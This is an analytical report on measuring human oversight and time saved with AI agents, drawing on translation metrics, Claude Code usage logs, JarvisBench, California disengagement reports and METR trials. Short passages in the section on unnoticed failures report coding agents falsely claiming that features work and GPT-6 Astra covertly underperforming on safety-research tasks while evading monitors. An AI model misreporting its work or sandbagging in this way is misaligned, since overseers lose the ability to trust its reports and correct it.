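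An evaluator can detect effort that leaves no trace by giving the person a second task to do at the same time. Olsen and Goodrich suggest asking a robot's operator to count birds along the route. If the operator counts more birds with a new interface and the robot arrives no later, the operator must be giving the robot less attention. They cite an experiment in which people driving a robot completed many more mental arithmetic problems when the robot handled more of the driving. An evaluator could test a coding agent similarly by counting how many routine emails a developer answers while supervising it. This test would compare agents rather than measure effort in minutes, and it would be much easier to run in a laboratory than in an office.

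### The precedent of machine translation

Translators have worked with imperfect AI output for longer than most professions. Many now do post-editing, which means correcting a machine translation instead of starting from scratch. Translation researchers have tried to measure progress using automatic scores, edit counts and editing time, but these measures often give conflicting results.

The best-known automatic score is BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced in 2002 as an "understudy" for human judges. It measures what share of a translation's words and short phrases also appear in professional translations of the same text, called references, and it penalizes translations that are too short. A word earns credit at most as many times as it appears in any single reference. If the machine's output is the word "the" seven times and the reference contains it twice, the output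 scores 2/7 for single words instead of 7/7.

Developers can easily run BLEU after every change to their system, but nobody can tell from a score of 0.30 how much work a translator would need to do to make the text publishable. The score also depends on the number of reference translations. In the original tests, a human translator scored 0.35 against four references and 0.26 against two.

Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, counted edits instead. Their translation edit rate (TER) is the number of edits needed to turn the output into a reference translation, divided by the number of words in the reference. Inserting, deleting or replacing a word counts as one edit, and so does moving a phrase. For example, the output "this week the Saudis denied information published in the New York Times" needs two edits to replace "the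 Saudis" with "Saudi Arabia", one to move "this week" after "denied" and one to add "American" before the newspaper's name. The reference has 13 words, so the TER is 4/13, or 31%, although the only real fault is the missing word "American".

Snover and colleagues had people edit the machine's output until it was fluent and had the right meaning, then counted the edits between the two versions. This measure, the human-targeted translation edit rate (HTER), avoids penalising acceptable differences in wording. On 100 sentences translated from Arabic by two systems, the average edit rate fell from 49.6% with TER to 33.5% with HTER. HTER correlated with human ratings of quality at 0.63, compared with 0.39 for BLEU. Two sets of human ratings correlated with each other at only 0.48.

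HTER is a good measure of quality but a worse measure of effort. The editors took three to seven minutes per sentence, partly because Snover and colleagues had coached them to make as few edits as possible. A working translator in a hurry might retype the whole sentence in one minute, making many more edits in much less time.

In 2001, the translation researcher Hans Krings distinguished three kinds of post-editing effort: temporal (the time taken), technical (the insertions, deletions and moves) and cognitive (the thinking). HTER measures only technical effort. In *Post-editing time as a measure of cognitive effort*, Koponen, Aziz and colleagues argue that some errors take more thought to fix than others, and propose using editing time to capture part of the difference.

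Terribile (2023), in *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?*, analysed 90 million words translated by 879 linguists for a translation company over two and a half years. Post-editing was usually, but not always, faster than translating from scratch, and the amount of editing did not correlate strongly with speed. This matters to translators because some companies base their pay on the amount of editing. A translator who spends ten minutes confirming that an unusual term is correct, and leaves it unchanged, would get no credit for that work.

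*Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues, 2021) tested whether better machine translation saves time. Fifteen professionals edited English-to-Czech translations from 13 systems, mixed with human translations and untranslated text. Output from systems with higher BLEU scores needed fewer changes, but BLEU did not reliably predict editing time. An earlier study found that each extra BLEU point cut editing time by 3% to 4%, but it used older systems whose quality the researchers deliberately reduced. Most of the newer systems were good and had similar scores, so reading and checking probably took more of the time. The editors also changed the human translations, though less than the machine ones, so some edits must reflect personal taste and would remain even with a perfect system.

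Time is hard to measure because software can't tell whether a translator is thinking or has left the room. Terribile's data exclude any pause of more than two minutes, which removes breaks but also longer periods of research and reading. Zouhar and colleagues capped the thinking time before the first edit at ten seconds per word, and report that the choice of filter significantly affects the results. Anyone who measures active minutes with a coding agent also has to decide how to filter pauses, and a two-minute limit would delete most of the 25-minute review in the earlier example.

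The translation company Translated has presented editing time as a measure of AI progress in general. Its *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* (2022) tracks the seconds per word that professionals spend checking and correcting machine translations, using records of more than two billion edits. The company found a nearly straight decline since 2014 and projected that the figure would reach one second per word within several years, at which point checking a machine translation would take no longer than checking a colleague's.

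The data are impressive, but Translated excluded sentences that needed no edits, where the machine did best. Suppose edited sentences take four seconds per word and unedited ones take one second per word to check. If the share of sentences that need no edits rises from 10% to 50%, the average for all sentences falls from 3.7 seconds to 2.5, but the average for edited sentences stays at four. The company also excluded sentences that took more than ten seconds per word, which would hide any decline in the number of very difficult ones. Both exclusions could make progress look slower than it was. The claim about AI in general is a larger problem, because how much help translators need is weak evidence of how much help accountants or programmers need.

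### What one instruction achieves

All of these measures add up the effort for a whole job or text. A manager might also want to know which instructions were worth giving. In *From Tasks to Turns* (October 2026), Wang, Su and colleagues try to measure this for each turn, meaning a human instruction and the agent's work that follows it.

Wang and colleagues save one checkpoint of the job just before an instruction and another after the work that follows. An agent then finishes the job from each checkpoint without further help, using the same model, budget and stopping rules. They compare the quality of the two final results and the number of tokens the agent needed to finish. If it needs 100,000 tokens from the earlier checkpoint and 60,000 from the later one, the ratio of the later count to the earlier is 0.6.

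An instruction can increase the total computation even when the ratio is below 1. If the agent had already used 50,000 tokens between the two checkpoints, the whole job took 110,000 tokens instead of 100,000. In a set of code-repair tasks where another model played the human, the agent needed over 20% fewer tokens from the later checkpoint in 63% of the comparisons with equal final quality. Yet the guided sessions used about 34,000 tokens on average, including the guiding model's, while the agent working alone used about 17,000.

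For real users, Wang and colleagues took 600 pairs of checkpoints from 85 recorded sessions of coding and writing tasks. They had valid measurements of both quality and computation for 506 of them. The final result was better from the later checkpoint in 49 cases, worse in 48 and equal in 409. These are the 409 comparisons with equal quality:

| Tokens needed from the later checkpoint | Comparisons | Share |
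|---|---|---|
| Over 20% fewer | 112 | 27% |
| Within 20% | 169 | 41% |
| Over 20% more | 128 | 31% |

A test that looked only at the final result would treat all 409 as identical. But we can't conclude that 112 instructions helped and 128 got in the way, because the later checkpoint comes after both the instruction and some of the agent's own work. The comparison measures their combined effect. To isolate the instruction's effect, researchers would need to let the agent do a similar amount of work without it and compare the two positions. Wang and colleagues say that their results do not show the causal effect of individual instructions.

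Chance could also explain many of the differences. When the researchers repeated runs from the same checkpoint in the code-repair tasks, two runs' token counts could easily differ by a factor of two, and about a tenth of the pairs differed by more than a factor of three. With that much variation, a 20% difference in a single comparison means very little. The real-user results are also nearly balanced: quality was better in 49 cases and worse in 48, and computation was lower in 112 and higher in 128. Random variation would produce a similar pattern, but so would helpful and unhelpful instructions that cancelled each other out.

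The study by Wang and colleagues doesn't measure human effort. It counts an instruction that took a second to type and one that took an hour of thought as one turn each. The researchers deliberately keep human time separate from tokens, and suggest that future studies record human time as well. Combining the two would show how much computation or quality each minute of a person's attention yields.

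### Gain per request for attention

Chen and Chen (2026), in *JarvisBench*, divide an improvement in results by the number of times a system asks for help. They place an assistant model, which they call Jarvis, between a user and one or more working agents. When the work reaches a decision that only the user can make, such as whether to authorise a step, the assistant should pause the agent, ask the user one question and pass on the answer. The benchmark has 20 jobs for single agents and ten projects that several agents share, all scored from 0 to 100. The efficiency measure is:

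attention efficiency = (score with the assistant − score without it) / (100 × average number of requests)

With Claude Opus 4.8 as the working agent, the average score on the shared projects was 52.6 without an assistant. Adding one of four assistant models gave these results:

| Assistant model | Gain in score | Requests per project | Attention efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 28.2 | 1.0 | 0.28 |
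| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.5 | 0.7 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 12.4 | 0.3 | 0.41 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16.0 | 0.8 | 0.20 |

DeepSeek V4-Pro has the highest efficiency but the smallest gain, because it asked only about three questions across all ten projects. An assistant can get a high efficiency by asking only when the benefit is obvious and skipping other useful questions. GPT-5.6-Sol asked 0.7 more questions per project than DeepSeek V4-Pro and gained 15.8 more points, or about 23 points for each additional question. Most users would probably want an assistant to ask those questions too. But with only ten projects, one or two lucky questions could change the ranking.

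The gains also depend on the working agent. On the single-agent jobs, GPT-5.6-Sol as the assistant added 24.1 points to Claude Opus 4.8's score with 0.70 requests per job. When another copy of GPT-5.6-Sol did the work, the gain was only 4.9 points with 0.55 requests per job. The efficiency was 0.34 with Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.09 with GPT-5.6-Sol, so it describes a pair of models and not the assistant alone.

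Chen and Chen chose jobs in which one short answer from the user could substantially improve the result, and in the runs without an assistant, the user was unavailable after the initial request. Both choices favour assistants that ask questions. In ordinary work, many jobs need no further input, and an assistant that interrupted those would waste the user's attention. The benchmark would not detect such unnecessary questions, because every job in it contains a decision for the user.

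The user is also a language model with a prepared profile, so answering a request takes it no effort. A real person has to stop what they are doing, remember the project and perhaps open a file before they can answer. If that took ten minutes each time, GPT-5.6-Sol would take up ten minutes of the person's attention per project to score its 28 points, and DeepSeek V4-Pro would take up three minutes to score its 12. The formula also counts every request equally, though a simple yes or no might take seconds and approving a contract could take an hour.

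## What usage logs show about interventions and autonomy

A company that runs a coding agent can see in its usage logs how long the agent works between messages and how often people stop it. Developers publish these figures as signs that agents are becoming more autonomous. The logs cover far more people than any laboratory study of neglect time or fan-out, but the company does not control what users ask for or how closely they watch the agent.

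### From log to figure

A usage log lists events and their times. Suppose a developer sends a request at 10:00, and the agent edits two files, runs some tests and finishes at 10:06. The turn lasted six minutes, even if the developer spends another 14 minutes reading the result before replying. The University of Washington's *SyFI Trace Atlas* measures response times this way, including any time the agent spends waiting for its tools. If the tests ran for five of the six minutes, the agent itself worked for only one. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, an analysis of Claude Code records by a company that sells software for managing engineering teams, describes an agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build to finish.

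Interruptions are easy to count because the log records each one as a separate event. Other interventions look like ordinary messages, so researchers usually have a language model classify them using a written rule. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) counts a message as pushback if the person says the agent got something wrong, stops it early, or changes the approach because of what the agent did. It excludes messages that only supply information the agent could not have had. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) treats supplying missing information as a kind of correction. A message such as "the client's server runs an older version of Python" could therefore count as an intervention in *SWE-chat* but not in *SWE-WhatIf*.

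Using a language model to find objections in usage logs also introduces errors. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, had GPT-5.4 search 20,574 real coding sessions for moments when a developer objected to what an agent had done. It flagged 29,896 moments, but a second pass that checked each one against the conversation kept 16,118, so the first count was 85% higher than the second. One common error was flagging behaviour that GPT-5.4 judged to be wrong but the developer had not complained about.

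### Anthropic's study of Claude Code

The best-known figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). The paper measured how long Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and had hardly changed for months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes around the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, then declined somewhat.

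By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can switch on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of their sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions in Anthropic employees' Claude Code sessions fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Claude read each session, assigned the task to one of four complexity levels and judged whether the work had met its goal. The hardest tasks were those it placed in the top level.

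Two later analyses provide a partial check. Baumann and colleagues collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs, and reported turn lengths for Claude Code. Jellyfish Research used records from companies.

| | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues | Jellyfish Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data up to | February 2026 | September 2026 | April 2026 |
| Median duration | 45 seconds | 20 seconds | 1 minute |
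| 99.9th percentile | 25 to 45 minutes | 55 minutes | 94 minutes |
| Turns interrupted | 5% to 9% | 4.5% | Not measured |

All three found that most turns are very short and a few are very long. The exact numbers are hard to compare because Jellyfish Research includes idle time in its durations and rounds them up to whole minutes, so its median of one minute is the lowest value possible.

The studies disagree about whether Claude or the user stops the work more often. Anthropic found that Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in about 3% of turns, less often than people interrupted. Their example of a clarification request uses Claude Code's dedicated question tool, so they may have missed questions at the end of ordinary replies.

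### From longer turns to capability

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Its main evidence is that the longest turns lengthened smoothly, whereas better models alone should have produced a jump at each release. Anthropic suggests that heavy users were learning to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious work while the product was also improving.

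This is good evidence that new models were not the only cause, but they could still have been a major one. People need time to learn what a new model can do, so its effect on their habits might build up over weeks. Anthropic also plots a seven-day average, which would blur a small jump. Longer turns are not necessarily better, either. The turn data do not include whether the work succeeded, and 17% of the interruptions that Anthropic examined happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

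A change in who uses the product can also move the 99.9th percentile a long way. Suppose 1% of heavy users' turns last more than 45 minutes and nobody else's do. If heavy users account for 5% of all turns, only one turn in 2,000 exceeds 45 minutes, so the 99.9th percentile is below 45 minutes. If their share grows to 10%, the 99.9th percentile reaches 45 minutes, even though the model is the same and nobody has changed how they work. An influx of beginners would lower it. Anthropic thinks this may help explain the decline after mid-January, because the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February. People may also have returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

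A more capable model can even shorten turns by finishing the same work sooner, and so can a faster version of the same model. Anthropic had recently released a mode that generated text 2.5 times as fast, which would cut a 45-minute turn spent entirely on generating text to 18 minutes.

Splitting the data by model should make the effect of a release easier to see. Jellyfish Research did this for Claude Opus 4.6 and its successor, Opus 4.7. The longest turns with Opus 4.6 consistently lasted about 70 to 100 minutes. With Opus 4.7, they rose above 150 minutes during early adoption, then settled near 90. Jellyfish Research concludes that the new model extended how long agents can run, but 90 minutes is within the old model's range. The temporary peak could equally reflect enthusiasts trying their most ambitious projects on a new release.

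The mix of tasks was also changing. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. It found that the share devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share devoted to operating software, such as deploying it or running data pipelines, rose from 14% to 21%. Operating software probably involves more waiting, which would lengthen turns even if the model were no more capable.

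Anthropic also compares its longest turns, about 42 minutes at the 99.9th percentile, with METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly five hours. It warns that the two are not directly comparable. A model might take 42 minutes to finish a task that takes a person five hours, so the gap between the two figures is not evidence of an overhang. The internal results are better evidence because they include a measure of success.

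### Why people intervene more or less often

Experienced users approve more actions automatically, yet also interrupt more often. Anthropic explains this as a different way of supervising. Suppose each turn contains ten actions, about the average in Anthropic's later study. Over 100 turns, a new user who approves everything by hand makes 1,000 decisions and interrupts five times. An experienced user with auto-approval switched on makes no approvals and interrupts nine times. The experienced user interrupts nearly twice as often but has to act only nine times, compared with 1,005 for the new user.

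New users can refuse a bad action before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. This can be better supervision, because someone who has clicked "approve" several hundred times may have stopped reading what they approve. That depends on whether the nine interruptions come at the right moments, which the count does not measure.

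An interruption does not always mean that something went wrong. In Anthropic's sample, people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). In another 7%, they had received enough help to continue alone, and in 5% they had changed their minds about what they wanted.

The experienced users were also unusually heavy users. Anthropic's comparison covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Most people who disliked the tool had left long before that point. Some of the difference between new and experienced users may therefore come from who stayed rather than what they learned, and those who stayed may have taken on harder work that needed more input.

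Product design can also affect how often people interrupt an agent. In interviews for *From Watching to Steering* (2026), some people trusted a coding agent with the intermediate steps and cared mainly about the outcome, while others checked its work often. One participant liked being able to ask the agent about its current state without stopping it. If a developer added such a feature, interruptions would probably fall even if people watched just as closely.

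These problems apply to the fall from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions per session among Anthropic's staff. The number of interventions per session depends on how long sessions are. If staff intervened once every ten turns, splitting their work into sessions of 33 turns instead of 54 would produce the same fall without any change in the agent. The typical public session in the later study had only about four turns, so either staff sessions were much longer or Anthropic was counting interventions broadly.

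The agent apparently did better on hard tasks while people stepped in less, which makes it less likely that staff had simply stopped paying attention. However, the intervention figure is an average for sessions in general, while the success rate covers only the hardest tasks. The success rate also relies on Claude to judge Claude's work from transcripts. If newer models described their work more convincingly, the judge might count more successes even if the code were no better.

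Anthropic used a stricter test in its June study. To count as a verified success, a session also needed hard evidence, such as passing tests, a matching change saved to the project or explicit confirmation from the user. Sessions whose users showed at least intermediate expertise achieved partial success or better 91% to 92% of the time, but verified success only 28% to 33% of the time. Much of that gap comes from the looser standard and from good work that left no hard evidence, so the stricter rate is probably too low. But with a gap this large, a claim that success has doubled could depend heavily on the definition of success.

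People also stop intervening when they give up. Anthropic found that when sessions ran into trouble, novices abandoned 19% of them with no code written, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Someone who closes the program after one bad answer, without trying to correct it, will have fewer logged interventions than an expert who corrects the agent four times and gets what they wanted.

Some logs leave out such failures entirely. If a developer abandons all of the agent's output, the session may never reach the dataset that Baumann and colleagues collected. They gave the recorded sessions an average success score of 73 out of 100. If abandoned sessions missing from the dataset made up 20% of the total and scored zero, the average across all sessions would be 59.

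### Disengagements on California's roads

California published an intervention count for self-driving cars for more than a decade. Companies testing these cars on public roads had to report each year how far the cars had driven themselves and how often they had "disengaged". The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives the legal definition of a disengagement, which covered cases where the technology failed or safety required the driver to take over immediately.

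Miles per disengagement soon became a measure of progress. Automotive Fleet quoted Google's report that its cars' average for one type of disengagement had risen almost sevenfold, from 785 miles in late 2014 to 5,318 a year later. According to Claims Journal (2020), the companies themselves came to question the value of the figures, although no other standardised measure existed.

One dispute was about which events to include. If a test driver took the wheel because a cyclist wobbled, and engineers later decided that the car would have coped, the company could argue that safety had not required the takeover under the legal definition. VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports* reported critics' complaint that the wording gave companies room to withhold information. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) abolished the reports in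 2026. Its *Final Statement of Reasons*, by contrast, describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, and concludes that the rule did not provide meaningful safety insights. The same driving could produce very different counts under these two readings.

In *California Is Collecting the 2019 Robocar Disengagement Reports. It Should Stop*, Brad Templeton (2019) argued that counting disengagements pushed companies towards unsafe behaviour, and that the state should measure how safely they tested rather than how good their prototypes were. A test driver who waits to see whether the car will recover keeps the count down but puts people at greater risk. The nine companies that tested cars in 2016 reported 2,578 disengagements, and IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* found that none had resulted in an accident. The total doesn't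 show whether the drivers stepped in just in time or many of the takeovers were unnecessary.

The reports also covered a changing sample of cars. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), a press release about the last annual batch, notes that companies did not have to report disengagements once they operated under a deployment permit, so a company's miles dropped out of the data once its cars were good enough for commercial service. The DMV also says it did not design the reports for comparing companies.

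The written explanations of disengagements were more useful than the totals. U.S. DOT's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used them to classify the causes. A developer of coding agents could similarly learn more from why people interrupt the agents than from how often they do.

California's replacement rules, which the DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), rely less on a driver's decision to step in. Companies must report system failures, cars that get stuck in traffic lanes, and hard braking. A hard-braking event is a drop in speed of at least 3 metres per second, with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. A sensor can detect this even if no one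 is paying attention. For coding agents, the nearest equivalents would be failed tests and changes that developers later reverse.

### Failures that nobody notices

An intervention count can include only the failures that somebody noticed. Driverless cars are a clear example, because they had no test driver to take over. The California State Assembly notes that the DMV learned about cars stuck in the road only from social media and news reports.

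The coding logs studied by Tang and colleagues have a similar gap, since they leave out mistakes that developers fixed silently or never found. Developers' objections in these logs fell by roughly 12 per 100 turns between February 2025 and April 2026, according to the fitted trend. Part of this decline probably came from a shift towards command-line agents, which drew about 5 objections per 100 turns, compared with 13 for agents built into code editors. Even a complete switch would account for only 8 of the 12, so agents may well have improved too.

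Inaccurate self-reporting, such as an agent claiming that a feature works when it does not, made up 23% of the objections overall, and its share grew over the same period. This figure includes only the false claims that developers caught, since a developer who believes a claim has no reason to object. In the few cases where the log showed how a problem was resolved, the agent had fixed it without prompting only 3% of the time.

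A model may also do worse work without telling the user. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes a November 2026 report in which OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra had completed about 10% of the hidden grading items on coding tasks framed as safety research, compared with 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research. OpenAI also disclosed that its monitors had mostly missed such behaviour in its researchers' sessions.

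In a survey of 21 experienced developers who use coding agents, conducted for *Hedwig* (2026), the most common concern was subtle bugs that pass review, which 13 of them shared. Yet 11 preferred the agent to check in only at important milestones, which would reduce both interventions and chances to catch a bug early.

Baumann and colleagues provide some evidence that these worries are justified. They compared sessions where agents wrote more than 99% of the code that developers kept with sessions where people and agents shared the writing. Developers pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts in both, so judging the agents by how often people objected would have shown almost no difference. But an automatic security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in the code written almost entirely by agents, about three times the rate in the shared code (0.15). The two groups of sessions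 may have involved different kinds of software, and scanners miss some problems and raise false alarms.

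## Estimating how much human time AI saves

Usage logs record what people did with an agent, but not how long the same work would have taken them without it. The formula for human time per accepted job uses that time as a known input. Nobody observes it in ordinary work, because someone who has finished a job with AI has no reason to redo it without AI.

Two common figures depend on how long work would have taken without AI. The time savings factor is the estimated human time for a task without AI, divided by the human time spent on it with AI. Uplift is the causal change in a person's output or speed from having AI. If an accountant spends one hour with an agent on a report that would have taken four hours, the time savings factor is 4. But if the agent helps with nothing else that week, 40 hours of work take 37, so the accountant's uplift is only about 8%.

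Researchers have four main ways to fill the gap:

| Method | Source of the time without AI | Cost | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | People do some of the tasks without AI | High, because somebody must pay for the slow work | Too low if keen AI users stay away |
| Transcripts | A model estimates it from records of AI sessions | Low once people share their records | Too high |
| Finished work | A model estimates it from the final product | Low, especially for public projects | Too high |
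| Survey | People guess | Low | Usually too high |

### METR's 2025 trial

A randomised trial assigns tasks at random to be done with or without AI. With enough tasks, the two groups should be about equally hard, so a clear difference in completion time should come from the AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial of this kind, which METR ran between February and June 2025.

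The 16 developers in the study had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average and were paid $150 an hour. They listed real bugs and features they wanted to work on, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor (a code editor with a built-in agent) and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported the time they spent, including time on changes a reviewer asked for.

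It matters that the developers listed the tasks before the coin flip. Earlier field experiments counted things like lines of code or pull requests (proposed changes to a project), and found that AI raised these counts by 14% to 51%. But the counts also rise when AI writes longer code to do the same thing, or when people split one change into several. In METR's trial, developers wrote 47% more lines per forecast hour of work when they could use AI, but took longer to finish.

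Across 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. The simple averages differed by 34%, but the tasks randomly assigned to allow AI were by chance slightly harder, and the 19% figure corrects for this using the developers' own forecasts.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. On a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they expected to need 76 minutes with it and believed afterwards that they had needed 80, but they actually needed 119. After reading a description of the trial, experts in economics predicted 61 minutes and experts in machine learning predicted 62. The developers' forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would be long, even though they misjudged the effect of AI.

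In the screen recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they had to write prompts, wait for answers and review them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues think familiarity with the projects also contributed to the slowdown, because the developers knew things about the code that the AI did not. The researchers warned against applying the result to unfamiliar code, small new projects or later models.

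Those models are now long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about AI today. The gap between what people believed and what happened is still relevant, because surveys rely on the same kind of judgement.

### Why METR had to redesign the trial

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the original study, and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, published the estimates the following February but called them an unreliable signal. A minus sign in this table means that tasks took less time with AI:

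| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten who returned, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero. A bigger sample would narrow them, but METR was more worried about selection effects, the distortions that arise when the tasks or people in a study are not a fair sample. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

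Leaving out a few tasks that AI speeds up greatly can make a trial much underestimate the time saved. Suppose a developer has eight ordinary tasks, which take 2 hours each by hand and 1.8 with AI, and two longer tasks, which take 20 hours each by hand and 2 with AI. All ten would take 56 hours by hand and 18.4 with AI, a saving of 67%. If the developer submits only the eight ordinary tasks, the trial compares 16 hours by hand with 14.4 with AI, a saving of 10%.

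Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had been randomly assigned to do without AI, and one completed none of them. If developers give up on the longest of these tasks, the remaining ones make work without AI look faster than it is. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speed-up, though it says selection seemed to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias.

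The possible fixes have drawbacks. METR could pay more and run shorter, more intensive experiments. It could also assign AI access by person instead of by task, so that nobody could hold back particular tasks. But the people who most dislike working without AI would then be even less likely to join, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect.

In November 2026, METR tried another approach in the pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*. Every participant tried to make the same model fine-tuning script run faster. They were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and each had eight hours of active working time. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

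Participants in this design don't have to give up AI, so they have much less reason to refuse, and they don't choose the tasks. But the 1.8 figure compares one model with another on a single task, so it doesn't measure how much time either model saves over working by hand. METR could repeat the comparison for each new model and multiply the results to show how much faster people have become since Opus 4.6, although a task that suits one model might not suit the next.

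### METR's transcript method

A cheaper option is to let people work as they like and have a model estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (Tamkin and McCrory, 2025) did this for 100,000 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot. In February 2026, Amy Deng of METR adapted the method to coding agents, using 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven METR technical staff produced in January.

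Deng first estimated how long each person had worked with the agent. She divided the day into 10-minute windows and counted each window in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted only once, even if the person typed in several sessions. For example, if a developer sends messages at 9:02 and 9:07, then one at 9:33 and another in a different session at 9:36, the messages fall in two windows, so the estimate is 20 minutes.

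The next step was to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. GPT-4o shortened each transcript by summarising the agent's actions but keeping the code changes. GPT-5 then worked out which requests had succeeded and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the successful output. Its instructions were to count no time for failed or abandoned work, setting up the agents, or fixing trivial bugs that the agent had introduced.

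The time savings factor for each person and day is the estimated time the work would have taken without AI divided by the estimated working time. If GPT-5 estimated that the developer's morning work would have taken an hour without AI, the factor would be 60/20, or 3. But if the developer had spent the time from 9:10 to 9:30 reading the agent's code without typing, the true working time would be 40 minutes and the factor would be 1.5. The windows can also overstate working time, since a message that takes ten seconds to type counts as ten minutes.

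For the seven staff, the factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. Deng checked GPT-5's time estimates against 34 human estimates. Four staff members estimated the time for 26 of their own transcripts, and another estimated eight from the resulting code and issues. GPT-5's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the human ones, and the two sets correlated at 0.83 on a logarithmic scale.

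That correlation is high, but it would be just as high if GPT-5 had doubled every estimate, which would make the time savings factors twice as large as they should be. GPT-5 gave a longer time than the person did in most of the 34 cases. It tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining. It also read each transcript separately, so it could count work that somebody undid in a later session. When Deng asked several staff members how much faster Claude Code had made their day's work, all their answers were below her central estimates.

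METR calls the factor a soft upper bound on uplift. One reason is that staff are usually faster at their own specialty than the general "experienced engineer" in GPT-5's estimates. The transcripts also leave out work that people do without the agent. In METR's example, a researcher spends four hours coding with a factor of 4 and four hours in meetings. Without AI, the same day would take 16 + 4 = 20 hours, so the overall factor is 20/8, or 2.5.

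People also use AI for work they would not otherwise have done. One staff member assessed eight pieces of work from the finished code. The equivalent of 3.5 of them were in this category, and they made up about 47% of that person's estimated time without AI. If the same share applied to someone with a factor of 4, and the extra work were worthless, the factor on the remaining output would be 0.53 × 4, or about 2.1.

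The bound is "soft" because some errors could make it too low. For example, a person might save even more time on AI-assisted work that the Claude Code transcripts don't include, such as research in a chatbot, although METR doubts that this was true of its own staff.

### Running several agents at once

The staff member with the highest factor also ran the most agents at once. METR counted how many main agents were active on average while each person was using Claude Code:

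| Staff member | Average agents at once | Hours with Claude Code per active day | Time savings factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.32 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| B | 1.52 | 4.1 | 6.3 |
| C | 1.40 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| D | 1.17 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| E | 1.19 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| F | 1.26 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| G | 1.05 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

Staff member A often has more than ten terminal sessions open and writes detailed plans with instructions for checking the result, which sometimes lets an agent work alone for one to three hours or more. With only seven people, we can't tell whether running more agents saved time or whether the people who did so had more suitable work. Taken literally, A's figures imply about 130 hours of unassisted work per active day and more than 3,400 hours over the month, which is nearly two years of full-time work. METR does not believe that people created that much extra value.

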